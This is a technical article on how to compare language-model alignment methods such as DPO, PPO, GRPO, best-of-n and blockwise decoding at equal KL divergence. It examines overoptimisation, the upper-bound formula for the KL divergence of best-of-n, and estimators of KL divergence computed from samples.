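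Taking the highest point at each KL also favours whichever method has more points. If seven settings are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 3 points, the highest will overstate the true win rate by about 4 points on average. The search ranges of He and colleagues contain 24 combinations of settings for DPO, 15 for GRPO and 100 for Ultra-DPO, their own method, which extends DPO with a training term computed on the model's fresh responses. If they ran every combination, and all the settings of a method were equally good, selection alone would inflate a single-run win rate by about 2.3 points for DPO and 3.0 for Ultra-DPO. Ultra-DPO's reported lead over DPO is 3.5 points, so the 0.7-point difference in inflation probably explains only a small part of it. Choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and scoring them again on another would remove the bias.

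Equal tuning effort could also mean either an equal number of runs or equal computing time. Both definitions are defensible, and they favour different methods. On the same hardware, He and colleagues needed 18.7 GPU-hours for a DPO run, 30.6 for GRPO and 58.1 for PPO, including the reward model that GRPO and PPO require. Even when several PPO runs share one reward model, each PPO run takes more than twice as long as a DPO run.

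Finally, joining the points with straight lines is reasonable when the horizontal axis is KL itself. Suppose a system chooses at random between two checkpoints for each response. Its win rate is the weighted average of theirs, and its KL divergence is at most the same weighted average of theirs, because KL is a convex function of the aligned policy. Every point on the line is therefore achievable, whether or not a training run with an intermediate β would land there. This argument fails when the axis is the square root of KL, as in the fitted laws for overoptimisation, because a straight line on that axis can show a higher win rate than the mixture achieves at the same KL.

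### DPO against PPO with the true reward

The 2023 comparison by Rafailov and colleagues used a task with a known true reward, which came from a sentiment classifier. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews, then trained it to continue the opening words of a review with positive sentiment. For DPO, they sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six preference pairs per opening, 150,000 in total. They ran PPO with either a reward model learned from the same pairs or the classifier itself.

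"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" reports 22 training runs across all the methods tested. It gives the average true reward and the KL divergence, summed over the tokens of each response, at each checkpoint. DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, higher even than the version of PPO that trained on the true reward.

This result is mostly about optimisation. PPO and DPO optimise the same objective, whose exact solution is the tilted reference policy. When PPO trains on the true reward, it has no reward-model errors to exploit, so its shortfall must come from failing to reach the optimum. Better tuning or a better implementation could change that. Rafailov and colleagues improved on a standard PPO implementation by normalising the rewards and adjusting other settings, but results from one implementation can't establish that PPO is less efficient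 in general. Although DPO ranked first, a DPO model can still fall well short of the exact tilt.

The task also suited DPO unusually well. The preference pairs came from the reference policy itself, and the labels agreed perfectly with the reward used for evaluation. Real preference data often come from other models, and human labels are noisy. In the same paper's test on real preference data, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time, but the two policies were not compared at equal KL. The evidence for DPO at equal KL was therefore a reward curve from one small, artificial task.

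### Why DPO's win rate falls at high KL

DPO can overoptimise even though it has no separate reward model. In their 2024 experiments, Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare their models' summaries with human-written ones. The win rate rose with KL and then fell for DPO, IPO and SLiC. The runs with the weakest KL constraint reached their best win rate after a quarter of the training data, then got worse as KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model declined almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model held up better and showed little or no decline with IPO.

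They fitted the win rates with Gao and colleagues' PPO law, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence, and the error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The data thus support a win rate that rises and then falls as d grows, but don't distinguish between the two laws. As printed, the PPO law gives the reference policy a win rate of zero, so it must need an added constant when win rate replaces reward.

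The decline can happen without a reward model to exploit because DPO's loss depends only on how the policy changes the probabilities of the two responses in each pair relative to each other. The loss does not directly constrain the enormous number of responses outside the data. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that has three possible responses, A, B and C, where one comparison favours A over B and another favours B over A. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, any policy that gives A and B equal probability minimises the loss. One such policy gives A and B 5% each and C the remaining 90%, even though C appears in neither comparison. This policy has the same loss as the reference policy, and its KL divergence from the reference is 0.70 nats.

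Something similar happens in real training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tracked the probabilities of the preferred responses in the training data. Training on fixed pairs made these responses less likely, and apparently made the rejected ones even less likely. The lost probability has to go to other responses, and the preference data do little to determine which ones.

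This also means that training statistics are a poor guide to which checkpoint is best. In the 2024 summarisation experiments, a DPO model's accuracy at classifying preference pairs had little or no correlation with its win rate. He and colleagues found that DPO's accuracy on held-out pairs kept improving as KL rose, even after its win rate had begun to fall. Selecting checkpoints by loss or accuracy could therefore lead an experimenter to choose one well past the peak win rate, making DPO look worse than it is.

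### Fixed responses or fresh ones

DPO and PPO differ in their loss functions, in whether they use a reward model, and in whether they train on fixed responses or fresh ones from the current policy, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of fixed versus fresh responses by using IPO in every run. The offline runs trained on a fixed dataset of response pairs, while the online runs sampled new pairs from the current policy and used a preference model to pick each pair's winner.

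The experiment follows Gao and colleagues in using a gold model, here a preference model with 11 billion parameters. This model relabelled four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations, and it also judged the results. Offline runs trained directly on its labels. For online runs, the experimenters first trained a proxy preference model on the same labels. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

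At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, with the largest gaps in summarisation and helpfulness. Both versions eventually overoptimised.

The difference in tuning strengthens this conclusion. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline runs, but used one fixed configuration online. The extra tuning should have helped the offline runs, but they still performed worse. Their tuning advantage was smaller for summarisation, since the online configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on that task.

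The evaluation used prompts from the training set, so it does not show how large the gap would be on new prompts. It also measured win rates against a model trained online with the gold model as its reward, so the rankings could differ against the reference policy.

Tang and colleagues tested whether fresh responses help because online training sees a wider range of them. They saved every pair that an online run had generated and trained a new policy on those pairs in random order. On most of the datasets, the result was little better than ordinary offline training, and it came close to the online result only on the Chatbot Arena data. The offline win rate also stayed low when they built the fixed dataset from the strong responses of a finished online policy. Pairs that included at least one response from the starting model worked better.

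These results suggest that a policy learns most from comparisons between responses it is currently likely to give. Fixed pairs may work well near the reference policy but become less informative as the policy moves away, which would explain why the offline curves peak lower. Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly.

He and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with online versions of DPO and its relatives IPO and SimPO, using the same kind of learned reward model throughout. The two families had nearly indistinguishable curves of reward against KL. Efficiency at equal KL therefore seems to depend more on whether the training responses are freshly sampled than on whether the method is DPO or reinforcement learning.

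### The ranking depends on the KL budget

The 2026 comparison by He and colleagues is the clearest case of a ranking that holds over only part of the KL range. Their reference policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. They varied β to get policies at different KL divergences, from 0.001 to 0.5 for DPO and from 0.001 to 0.05 for GRPO. GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, compared each policy's responses with the reference policy's, presented in random order. They measured KL from the same reference policy but do not state which estimator they used.

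At low, comparable KL divergences, DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO. As KL increased, DPO's win rate peaked and then declined, while GRPO's kept rising along with the learned reward throughout the tested range. If the curves cross at a larger KL, GRPO would have the higher win rate beyond that point.

But a user with a large budget can still keep DPO's best checkpoint, so GRPO is the better choice only if it exceeds DPO's peak. In the win rates that He and colleagues report for HH-RLHF, DPO averages 84.3% and GRPO 81.6%, though DPO's lead is not certain with three seeds and a standard deviation of 1.9 points for GRPO. GRPO's curve also ends while it is still rising, so its peak is unknown. Gao and colleagues found that PPO eventually overoptimised too.

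He et al. attribute DPO's early lead to its use of human labels, whereas GRPO depends on a reward model that may be wrong. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In Tang et al.'s experiment, offline training had an even greater advantage of this kind, because its labels came from the same model that later judged the results, yet online training generally won at equal KL. The two experiments differ in model size, algorithm, data and judge, and any of these might explain the conflicting results.

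The ranking of DPO and GRPO may also depend on the data. When He and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 preference pairs covering varied instructions, GRPO won 74.2% of comparisons with the reference policy and DPO won 69.1%. These figures are not at matched KL, so they may reflect a real difference between the datasets or only different distances from the reference.

A change within a single method can produce the same kind of reversal. DPO tends to make responses longer, since people and judges often favour longer answers. One remedy is to add a length penalty to the loss, which Rafailov and colleagues tested in 2024 on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The penalty changed the win-rate curve but did not prevent overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. With the penalty, the model did better once they corrected the win rates for length, but it did worse than standard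 DPO in part of the KL range. They also found that length explained more of DPO's probability changes in smaller models and at smaller KL budgets. A comparison at low KL may therefore be especially sensitive to how the judge treats length.

### Measuring every method from the same starting model

Some methods replace their reference policy during training and others have no reference policy in their loss, so a fair comparison has to measure every final policy's KL divergence from the same model.

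The three-response example shows how badly a moving reference can mislead. Tilting the original reference policy with β = 0.5 moves it 0.13 nats. Using the result as the new reference and tilting again with the same rewards and β gives the same policy as a single tilt of the original with β = 0.25. That policy's win rate against the original reference is 0.74.

The second policy is only 0.10 nats from the new reference, but 0.44 nats from the original. Plotting it at 0.10 nats would make it appear to exceed the highest possible win rate at that distance, which is about 0.62. Adding the two steps' KLs also understates the distance from the original, giving 0.13 + 0.10 = 0.23 nats. When small steps go in the same direction, the total KL exceeds the sum of their KLs. If rewards are normally distributed, ten equal tilts of 0.1 nats each end 10 nats from the starting point, even though their KLs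 sum to only 1.

He and colleagues measured a method with several rounds correctly. The method, DICE, first runs DPO, then uses the trained model to rank new responses and runs DPO again on those rankings. They reported its KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model, alongside DPO and Ultra-DPO:

| Method | KL divergence from the common reference | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.85 | 84.9% |
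| Ultra-DPO | 46.79 | 87.8% |
| DICE, after one extra round | 61.63 | 82.9% |

Among these three runs, only DPO fits within a budget of 20 nats. With a budget of 50 nats or more, Ultra-DPO has the highest win rate, and DICE is never the best choice. The table does not show that Ultra-DPO beats DPO at equal KL, because Ultra-DPO moved almost three times as far from the reference policy. Its lead of 2.9 points is also slightly less than two standard errors with about 1,000 comparisons per method, assuming the samples are independent.

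Methods that train without a reference model also need to be compared at equal KL. SimPO scores a response by its average log probability per token and ignores the starting model, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops the KL penalty, but the experimenter can still measure how far each trained policy is from its starting model. ORPO merges supervised fine-tuning with preference training, so it starts one stage earlier than DPO, and the experimenter must choose which model to measure KL from. Measuring both methods from the model before fine-tuning includes DPO's supervised stage in its KL, while measuring both from DPO's fine-tuned reference gives ORPO a distance from a model it never used. Either choice can work if the experimenter applies it to both methods and reports it, but the rankings may differ.

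For the same reason, KL values from separate experiments should not be plotted on the same axis. Tang and colleagues warn that their KL values for small and large policies are not comparable, because each size had its own fine-tuned starting model. The warning also applies to the 2024 finding that a 1-billion-parameter model reached higher KL values than a 6.9-billion-parameter one. Those values measure divergence from different starting models, so they can't show that the smaller model lost more of its original abilities.

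## Best-of-n and the formula that overstates its KL divergence

Best-of-n never changes its reference policy, so it is clear which model to measure its KL divergence from, but the divergence is hard to compute. A trained model gives the probability of any response, so experimenters can use samples to estimate its KL divergence. Best-of-n is a selection procedure, so no network outputs the probability that it will return a particular response.

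Experimenters have therefore usually used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, as Gao and colleagues did when they compared best-of-n with PPO. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives this formula as the exact KL divergence for any distribution without point masses, which are single outcomes with positive probability. But every response that a language model can produce is a point mass. Beirami and colleagues proved that for language models the formula is only an upper bound, and that it can exceed the true KL divergence by an arbitrarily large amount.

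### From uniform draws to the formula

Place all the possible responses to a prompt along a line from 0 to 1, from the lowest reward to the highest, and give each a length equal to its reference probability. A uniformly random point on the line lands on each response as often as the reference policy would produce it. Best-of-n is then equivalent to drawing n such points and keeping the rightmost one, V. All n points fall below v with probability vⁿ, so if a response y occupies the interval from a to b, best-of-n returns it with probability

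$$\pi^{(n)}(y|x) = b^n - a^n.$$

Here b is the share of reference responses whose reward is no higher than y's, and a is the share whose reward is strictly lower. In the earlier three-response example, the poor, fair and good responses have the intervals 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.9 to 1. Best-of-4 returns them with probabilities of about 0.06, 0.59 and 0.34.

The formula comes from treating the position V as if it were the response. V has density $nv^{n-1}$, while a single reference draw has density 1, so the KL divergence between them is

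$$\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\log\left(nv^{n-1}\right)dv = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log V] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because log V averages −1/n. The first term is what a policy would cost if it sampled only from the top 1/n of responses. Best-of-n is less strict, since all n draws are sometimes mediocre, and this saves up to one nat.

In the same picture, V lies to the right of a fresh uniform point with probability E[V] = n/(n + 1), which is the win rate of best-of-n against the reference policy. Counting gives the same answer, because each of n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the best and best-of-n has n of them. This win rate holds only when the same reward function selects and judges the response.

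### Where the proof uses an inequality

A response occupies an interval, but the formula treats each point in it as a separate outcome. The density of V rises from a to b, and the formula counts this rise as extra divergence from the uniform distribution. Yet someone who sees only the response cannot tell where in its interval the point fell. The true KL divergence depends only on the interval's total probability, bⁿ − aⁿ, compared with its length. Beirami and colleagues show that

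$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n} = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \sum_y (b^n - a^n)\,g(a/b),$$

where g is the KL divergence between V's distribution inside the interval and a uniform distribution over the same interval. For a given n, it depends only on the ratio a/b. Since g is never negative, the formula is never too low.

The win rate n/(n + 1) is an upper bound for a similar reason. A response ties with itself, so its calibrated reward is the midpoint of its interval. But when V falls in the interval, V's average position is above the midpoint, so the continuous calculation counts each tie as more than half a win for best-of-n. For best-of-4 in the three-response example, the true KL divergence is 0.53 nats and the formula gives 0.64. The true win rate is 75.8%, and the bound is 80%.

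This proof assumes that no two responses have the same reward. Mroueh removes that assumption with the data processing inequality, under which passing two random quantities through the same procedure cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Converting a position on the line into a response is such a procedure. Responses can have equal rewards as long as they keep their relative frequencies, which random tie-breaking ensures. The formula is exact if there are infinitely many responses, each with a different reward, and the reward distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum response length can approach these conditions but not meet them.

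### An example with two outcomes

Beirami and colleagues use a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other, to show how large the error can be. Best-of-n returns the worse response only if all n draws produce it, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ.

| n | True KL (nats) | Formula (nats) | True win rate | n/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.131 | 0.193 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
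| 4 | 0.459 | 0.636 | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| 16 | 0.693 | 1.835 | 75.0% | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 5.909 | 75.0% | 99.9% |

The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, because best-of-n can at most return the better response every time. The win rate never exceeds 75% because the reference policy also gives the better response half the time, and those comparisons are ties.

Such cases arise in practice, for example when a reference policy solves a mathematics problem half the time and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. There may be millions of differently worded responses, but the reward divides them into only two groups. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, its KL divergence is exactly the value in the table. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that rewards such as the share of test cases a program passes also contain ties, so a response's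 rank under the reference policy is not exactly uniform, and solutions derived for continuous rewards become approximations.

### When the error is small and when it grows

When rewards have no ties, Beirami and colleagues bound the formula's error by

$$2n(n-1)\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^2.$$

The sum is the probability that two independent reference responses are identical, so the bound is four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws. If two responses match with probability one in a million, the formula overstates the KL divergence of best-of-64 by at most 0.008 nats. Long, open-ended answers sampled at an ordinary temperature usually match much less often than that.

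The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With ten equally likely responses and n = 10, repeats are almost certain and the bound is 18 nats, yet the formula gives 1.40 nats, close to the true value of 1.36. The error becomes serious when n times the probability of the chosen response is large. With the same ten responses and n = 100, the formula gives 3.62 nats, while the true value has levelled off at 2.30.

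Let ε∞ be the reference probability of the highest-reward response. As n grows, best-of-n returns that response almost every time, so its KL divergence approaches log(1/ε∞). The formula's value keeps growing with log n, so its error grows without limit, like log(nε∞) − 1 for large n. The error in the win rate instead approaches ε∞/2.

The true KL divergence can also level off and then rise again as n grows. The formula is smooth in n and does not show this plateau. In one of Beirami and colleagues' examples, there are five possible responses, of which the best has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best response, and its KL divergence is 1.41 nats, against 3.62 from the formula. At n = 1,000, the values are 1.82 and 5.91. Best-of-n regularly finds the top response only when n reaches about 10,000, after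 which the KL divergence rises towards 9.2 nats.

To test the formula on a real model, they sampled from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on four prompts. The prompts asked for the capital of France, the function of a computer motherboard, three tips for staying healthy, and a yes/no question made from a statement about rain tomorrow. The reward was the response's log-probability under the reference policy. On two of the prompts, including the one about France, the most likely response had a large probability, and the formula's value was far too high even when n was about 20. For example, suppose a model gives the same sentence 80% of the time and that sentence has the highest reward. The KL divergence of best-of-20 is then 0.22 nats, but the formula gives 2.05.

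Beirami and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the error, and their first reward made it as large as possible by always favouring the most probable response. A second reward, for brevity, gave similar results, but short responses also tend to be probable. A reward model that favours detailed answers would usually select less likely responses, so the error would be smaller. The experiment therefore shows that the error occurs in real models, but not how large it is on a typical alignment benchmark.

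### Estimating the true KL divergence

Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that uses the reference probability of the response that best-of-n returns. One can calculate it as follows:

1. Run best-of-n on a prompt and keep the selected response.
2. Add up the reference policy's log-probabilities for its tokens, at the same sampling settings, to obtain the response's probability ε.
3. Calculate q = (1 − ε)ⁿ, the probability that none of n reference draws is this response, and then

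$$d_n(\varepsilon) = (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{\varepsilon} + q\left[\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\log q)\right].$$

4. Average the results over repeated runs and over prompts.

The estimator treats the selected response as if it had the highest reward and occupied the interval from 1 − ε to 1. The first term is that response's exact contribution to the KL divergence. The second term treats everything below it as continuous, as the original formula does. The result is close to the original formula when nε is small and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large.

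In the two-outcome example, the estimator gives 0.179 nats at n = 2, 0.499 at n = 4 and 0.693 at n = 16. At n = 4 its error is 0.040 nats, compared with 0.177 for the formula. For best-of-4 in the three-response example, it averages 0.58 nats, about halfway between the true 0.53 and the formula's 0.64. On the Gemma prompts with a dominant response, it came very close to a tighter upper bound that uses the probability of the best response overall. Beirami and colleagues approximated this bound from 100 samples.

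#### Variance

The estimator always lies between zero and the value given by the original formula. At n = 1,000 that range is 5.9 nats wide, so the standard deviation is at most about 3 nats. The variance is highest when a rare response with a high reward appears in some runs but not others.

Beirami and colleagues state that on the order of log n × log(1/δ) runs are enough to bring the standard deviation of the average below δ. This is too optimistic, because it falls only with the square root of the number of runs. In the worst case, the required number grows like (log n/δ)². Guaranteeing a standard error of 0.1 nats at n = 1,000 would take about 870 runs, which can be spread over many prompts.

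#### Does the estimator give an upper bound on average?

Inserting ε∞ into $d_n$ would give a proven upper bound, but a single run gives only the probability of the response it selected, which may not be the best one possible. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is still an upper bound. They offer no proof, but found no counterexample in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

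The conjecture is true, and the paper's decomposition gives a short proof. The true KL divergence is the formula minus the average of g(a/b) over the responses that best-of-n returns. The estimator's average is the formula minus the average of $[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n]\,g(1-\varepsilon)$. A response with probability ε whose interval runs from a to b has a/b = 1 − ε/b, which is at most 1 − ε. If g is decreasing, then g(a/b) is at least g(1 − ε), so the estimator never subtracts too much on average.

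We can show that g falls as a/b rises by rescaling the interval to run from 0 to 1. The density of V inside it is then proportional to $(1+su)^{n-1}$, where u is the rescaled position and s = b/a − 1. The derivative of g with respect to s is the covariance of two increasing functions of u, which is never negative. So g rises with s, and s falls as a/b rises.

#### Tied rewards

The proof, like the estimator, assumes that every response has a different reward. With a right-or-wrong reward, a long correct solution may have a tiny probability even though half of all responses are correct and so have the same reward. Using that tiny probability as ε makes the estimator almost equal to the original formula, with nearly all of its error. ε should be the total probability of all the responses that share the reward.

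Another upper bound can be computed from the rewards alone. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that chooses among the n draws at random, with probabilities that grow exponentially with reward. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* proves that the variant's KL divergence is at most log n minus the average entropy of those selection probabilities. Ordinary best-of-n is the limiting case in which only the highest-reward draws can be selected. If k of the n draws tie for the highest reward, each has probability 1/k and the entropy is log k, so the KL divergence of best-of-n is at most the average of log(n/k).

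For the two-outcome example at n = 16, this bound gives about 0.73 nats, close to the true 0.69 and far below the formula's 1.84. When there are no ties, it gives log n, which is up to one nat higher than the formula. Both are proven upper bounds, so an experimenter can use whichever is smaller.

#### Sampling until a threshold

Rewind-and-repeat, a different selection rule, avoids the estimation problem. It keeps drawing responses until one reaches a chosen reward threshold, so its KL divergence is exactly log(1/w), where w is the share of reference responses that reach the threshold. Beirami and colleagues show that if the rule accepts the Mth draw, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of this KL divergence. The sum is zero when M = 1.

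However, rewind-and-repeat has a lower win rate than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. With continuous rewards, best-of-4 wins 80% of comparisons at 0.64 nats, while rewind-and-repeat wins 73.5%. Its advantage is that it needs only 1.9 draws on average, compared with four for best-of-4.

### The effect on published comparisons

Experimenters normally measure the win rate of best-of-n directly, so using the formula moves its points to the right without changing their height, which makes best-of-n look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published curves conservative. If best-of-n leads another method, correcting the KL values can only increase its lead, but if the other method leads, its advantage may come from the formula's error.

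The two-outcome example can produce such a false lead. In that example, the probability of the better response determines both a policy's win rate and its KL divergence. All policies that favour the better response therefore lie on the same curve, and none can outperform another at equal KL. Suppose someone measures a rival policy's KL divergence exactly but uses the formula for best-of-4's. The formula places best-of-4, which has a win rate of 71.9%, at 0.636 nats. A rival that is actually at 0.636 nats wins 74.5%, so it appears to lead by 2.6 points, entirely because the formula overstates best-of-4's KL divergence.

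The size of the error on a benchmark depends on the mixture of prompts. If a fifth of the prompts resemble the 80% example above and the formula is accurate on the rest, it overstates the average KL divergence by 0.36 nats at n = 20. An error of that size could matter at low KL divergences, where the win rate rises steeply, but would have little effect at 8 or 10 nats. The formula is probably accurate enough for long responses with a finely graded reward. For short answers, low sampling temperatures or right-or-wrong rewards, another method's lead over best-of-n is not reliable until someone recalculates the KL divergence of best-of-n.

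Plotting n/(n + 1) instead of a measured win rate would introduce an error in the opposite direction and give the same curve for every model and prompt. Some recent work, including *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), correctly describes the KL formula as an upper bound.

### Blockwise best-of-n and controlled decoding

Best-of-n needs exponentially more samples to move further from the reference policy. Blockwise best-of-n does this with less compute by selecting several times within one response. It draws n continuations of a fixed length, such as 16 tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and repeats until the response ends. The final response reflects a choice among a vast number of combinations, although the system generates only n versions of each block.

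Because the scoring has to work on unfinished text, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a prefix scorer to predict the average final reward if the reference policy completes the response from that point. They test two ways of training it. CD-FUDGE fits each prefix's score to the reward of the complete response the prefix came from, and CD-Q fits it to the average predicted score after the next token. The scorer can then select blocks or adjust the probability of every token, without changing the reference model's weights.

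#### Why only a bound is available

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its blocks, so the KL divergence of blockwise best-of-n is the sum of the divergences that each choice adds, averaged over the text so far. Each choice is an ordinary best-of-n step and adds at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues therefore obtain

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_B^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil\frac{|y|}{B}\right\rceil\right]\left(\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}\right),$$

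where B is the block length, |y| is the length of the response in tokens, and the brackets round the number of blocks up. For a 100-token response, 16-token blocks and n = 4, the bound is 7 × 0.636 = 4.45 nats. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 233 samples for the formula to give the same value.

The errors also add up across blocks, and they can be large when blocks are highly predictable. If the reference policy would write the same next block 90% of the time and that block has the highest score, choosing it adds at most 0.11 nats to the KL divergence but 0.64 nats to the bound. The bound also grows with the length of the selected responses, because longer responses contain more blocks. A reward that favours longer text therefore raises the bound even if each choice is no more selective than before.

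One could instead apply the estimator to each block, using the reference probability of the selected continuation, and add the results. By the proof above, the total would still be an upper bound on average if no two continuations have equal scores.

#### What the experiments support

Mudgal and colleagues compared these methods with best-of-n, PPO, and online versions of DPO and its relative IPO, using a small version of Google's PaLM 2 as the reference model. They measured the KL divergence of the trained policies but used the upper bounds on it for best-of-n and the blockwise methods. When the reward was response length, blockwise CD-Q with n = 6 reached about the same length and KL value as best-of-50. The bounds for these two settings match when a response has about three blocks.

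In tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise CD-Q had a much higher win rate than PPO and IPO at the same plotted KL. This result holds even if the bound is loose, because overstating blockwise CD-Q's KL can only put it at a disadvantage. The comparison with ordinary best-of-n is less certain. Best-of-n did better on helpfulness and harmlessness and on summarisation, but both KL values are upper bounds and the blockwise one may be much looser. Shorter blocks gave a worse trade-off, but some or all of that difference could come from error in the bound, since shorter blocks mean more choices per response and each choice adds its own error.

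One of the curves may instead understate its KL divergence. Mudgal and colleagues also applied blockwise selection to a model already trained with DPO, and this combination narrowly gave the best trade-off at larger KL divergences. They placed one point at about 5 nats by adding 2.5 for DPO and 2.5 for the blockwise step. As with repeated training rounds, such a sum can understate the distance from the original model when both steps favour the same responses, so the narrow lead is uncertain. A correct calculation would sample responses from the combined system, average the log ratio of the DPO model's probabilities to the original model's, and add the bound for the blockwise step.

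Comparing methods by n is not the same as comparing them at equal KL divergence. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tested responses of up to 256 tokens on 1,024 dialogue prompts, and scored each method by its worst-case reward across several objectives. Blockwise selection with 16-token blocks and n = 4 outperformed best-of-16 and saved computation by generating a quarter as many candidates. But a full-length response has 16 blocks, for which the KL bound is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. The blockwise method may have moved much further from the reference policy, so the result does not show that it would win at equal KL.

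## Measuring the KL divergence of a trained model from samples

Measuring a trained model's KL divergence doesn't require a formula like the one for best-of-n, but computing it exactly would require summing over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible responses of 20 tokens. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out that efficient exact methods exist for some very simple language models, but that there is little reason to expect one for neural networks.

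Experimenters estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the aligned policy and averaging some function of the probabilities that the aligned and reference policies assign to them. The estimate can be wrong by chance, or because the function works well only for small divergences. It can also be wrong because the probabilities come from a slightly different policy than the one that generated the responses, and drawing more samples does not fix this mismatch.

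### Four estimators

For a response y from the aligned policy, let r be the reference policy's probability of y divided by the aligned policy's. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares three estimators:

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The plain estimator, k₁, is the log ratio in the definition of KL divergence, so it is correct on average. It is negative whenever the reference policy gives the response a higher probability than the aligned policy, so the average of a small sample can be negative even though KL divergence never is.

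The squared estimator, k₂, is never negative, but its average is not the KL divergence. The two are close when the policies are close, because they agree to second order.

The estimator k₃ adds a control variate, r − 1, to k₁. This term averages to zero because the reference probabilities sum to one, and it tends to be high when k₁ is low, which cancels some of the noise. Since log r is at most r − 1, k₃ is never negative.

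Amini and colleagues propose a Rao-Blackwellised estimator, which replaces part of the sampling with an exact average. At each position in a sampled response, it calculates the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds up the results:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi(v|x,y_{<t})\log\frac{\pi(v|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v|x,y_{<t})},$$

where v runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. The plain estimator uses only the token that the policy happened to choose, while this one averages over every token it could have chosen. It is correct on average and never negative, and Amini and colleagues prove that its variance is no higher than that of k₁. Some randomness remains because the text before each position is still a sample.

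Suppose a response is a single token with two options. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the aligned policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, so the KL divergence is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value if the likely token appears | Value if the unlikely token appears | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.55 |
| k₂ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.12 |
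| k₃ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.20 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |

The first three estimators need only one log-probability per token from each model, while the Rao-Blackwellised estimator needs the full next-token distributions. The models compute these anyway, so the extra arithmetic is small, but storing them takes memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and four bytes per number, a 1,000-token response takes 600 MB per model, unless the software processes it in pieces. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) describe an estimator that needs less memory. It calculates the sum exactly for the k most likely tokens and uses one sampled token to estimate the rest, which keeps it correct on average for any k.

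### Why k₃ can fail at large divergences

A simple model shows how the estimators behave as the policies move apart. If the log ratio, −log r, is normally distributed with mean K, its variance must be 2K for r to have mean 1. The standard deviation of k₁ is then √(2K), the mean of k₂ is K + K²/2, and the variance of k₃ is $e^{2K} - 1 - 2K$.

| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of k₁ | Average of k₂ | Standard deviation of k₃ |
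|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 60 | 22,000 |

Schulman tested the estimators at KL divergences of 0.005 and 0.5 nats, where k₃ does well. But k₃ is less noisy than k₁ only below about 0.63 nats, and many published policies are several nats or more from their reference.

The remedy is to apply k₃ to each token and add up the results. The sum is still correct on average, and the divergence at a single token is usually small. If each token of a 200-token response contributes 0.05 nats and has a normally distributed log ratio, the per-token version of k₃ has a standard deviation of 1.0 nats, compared with 4.5 nats for the plain estimator.

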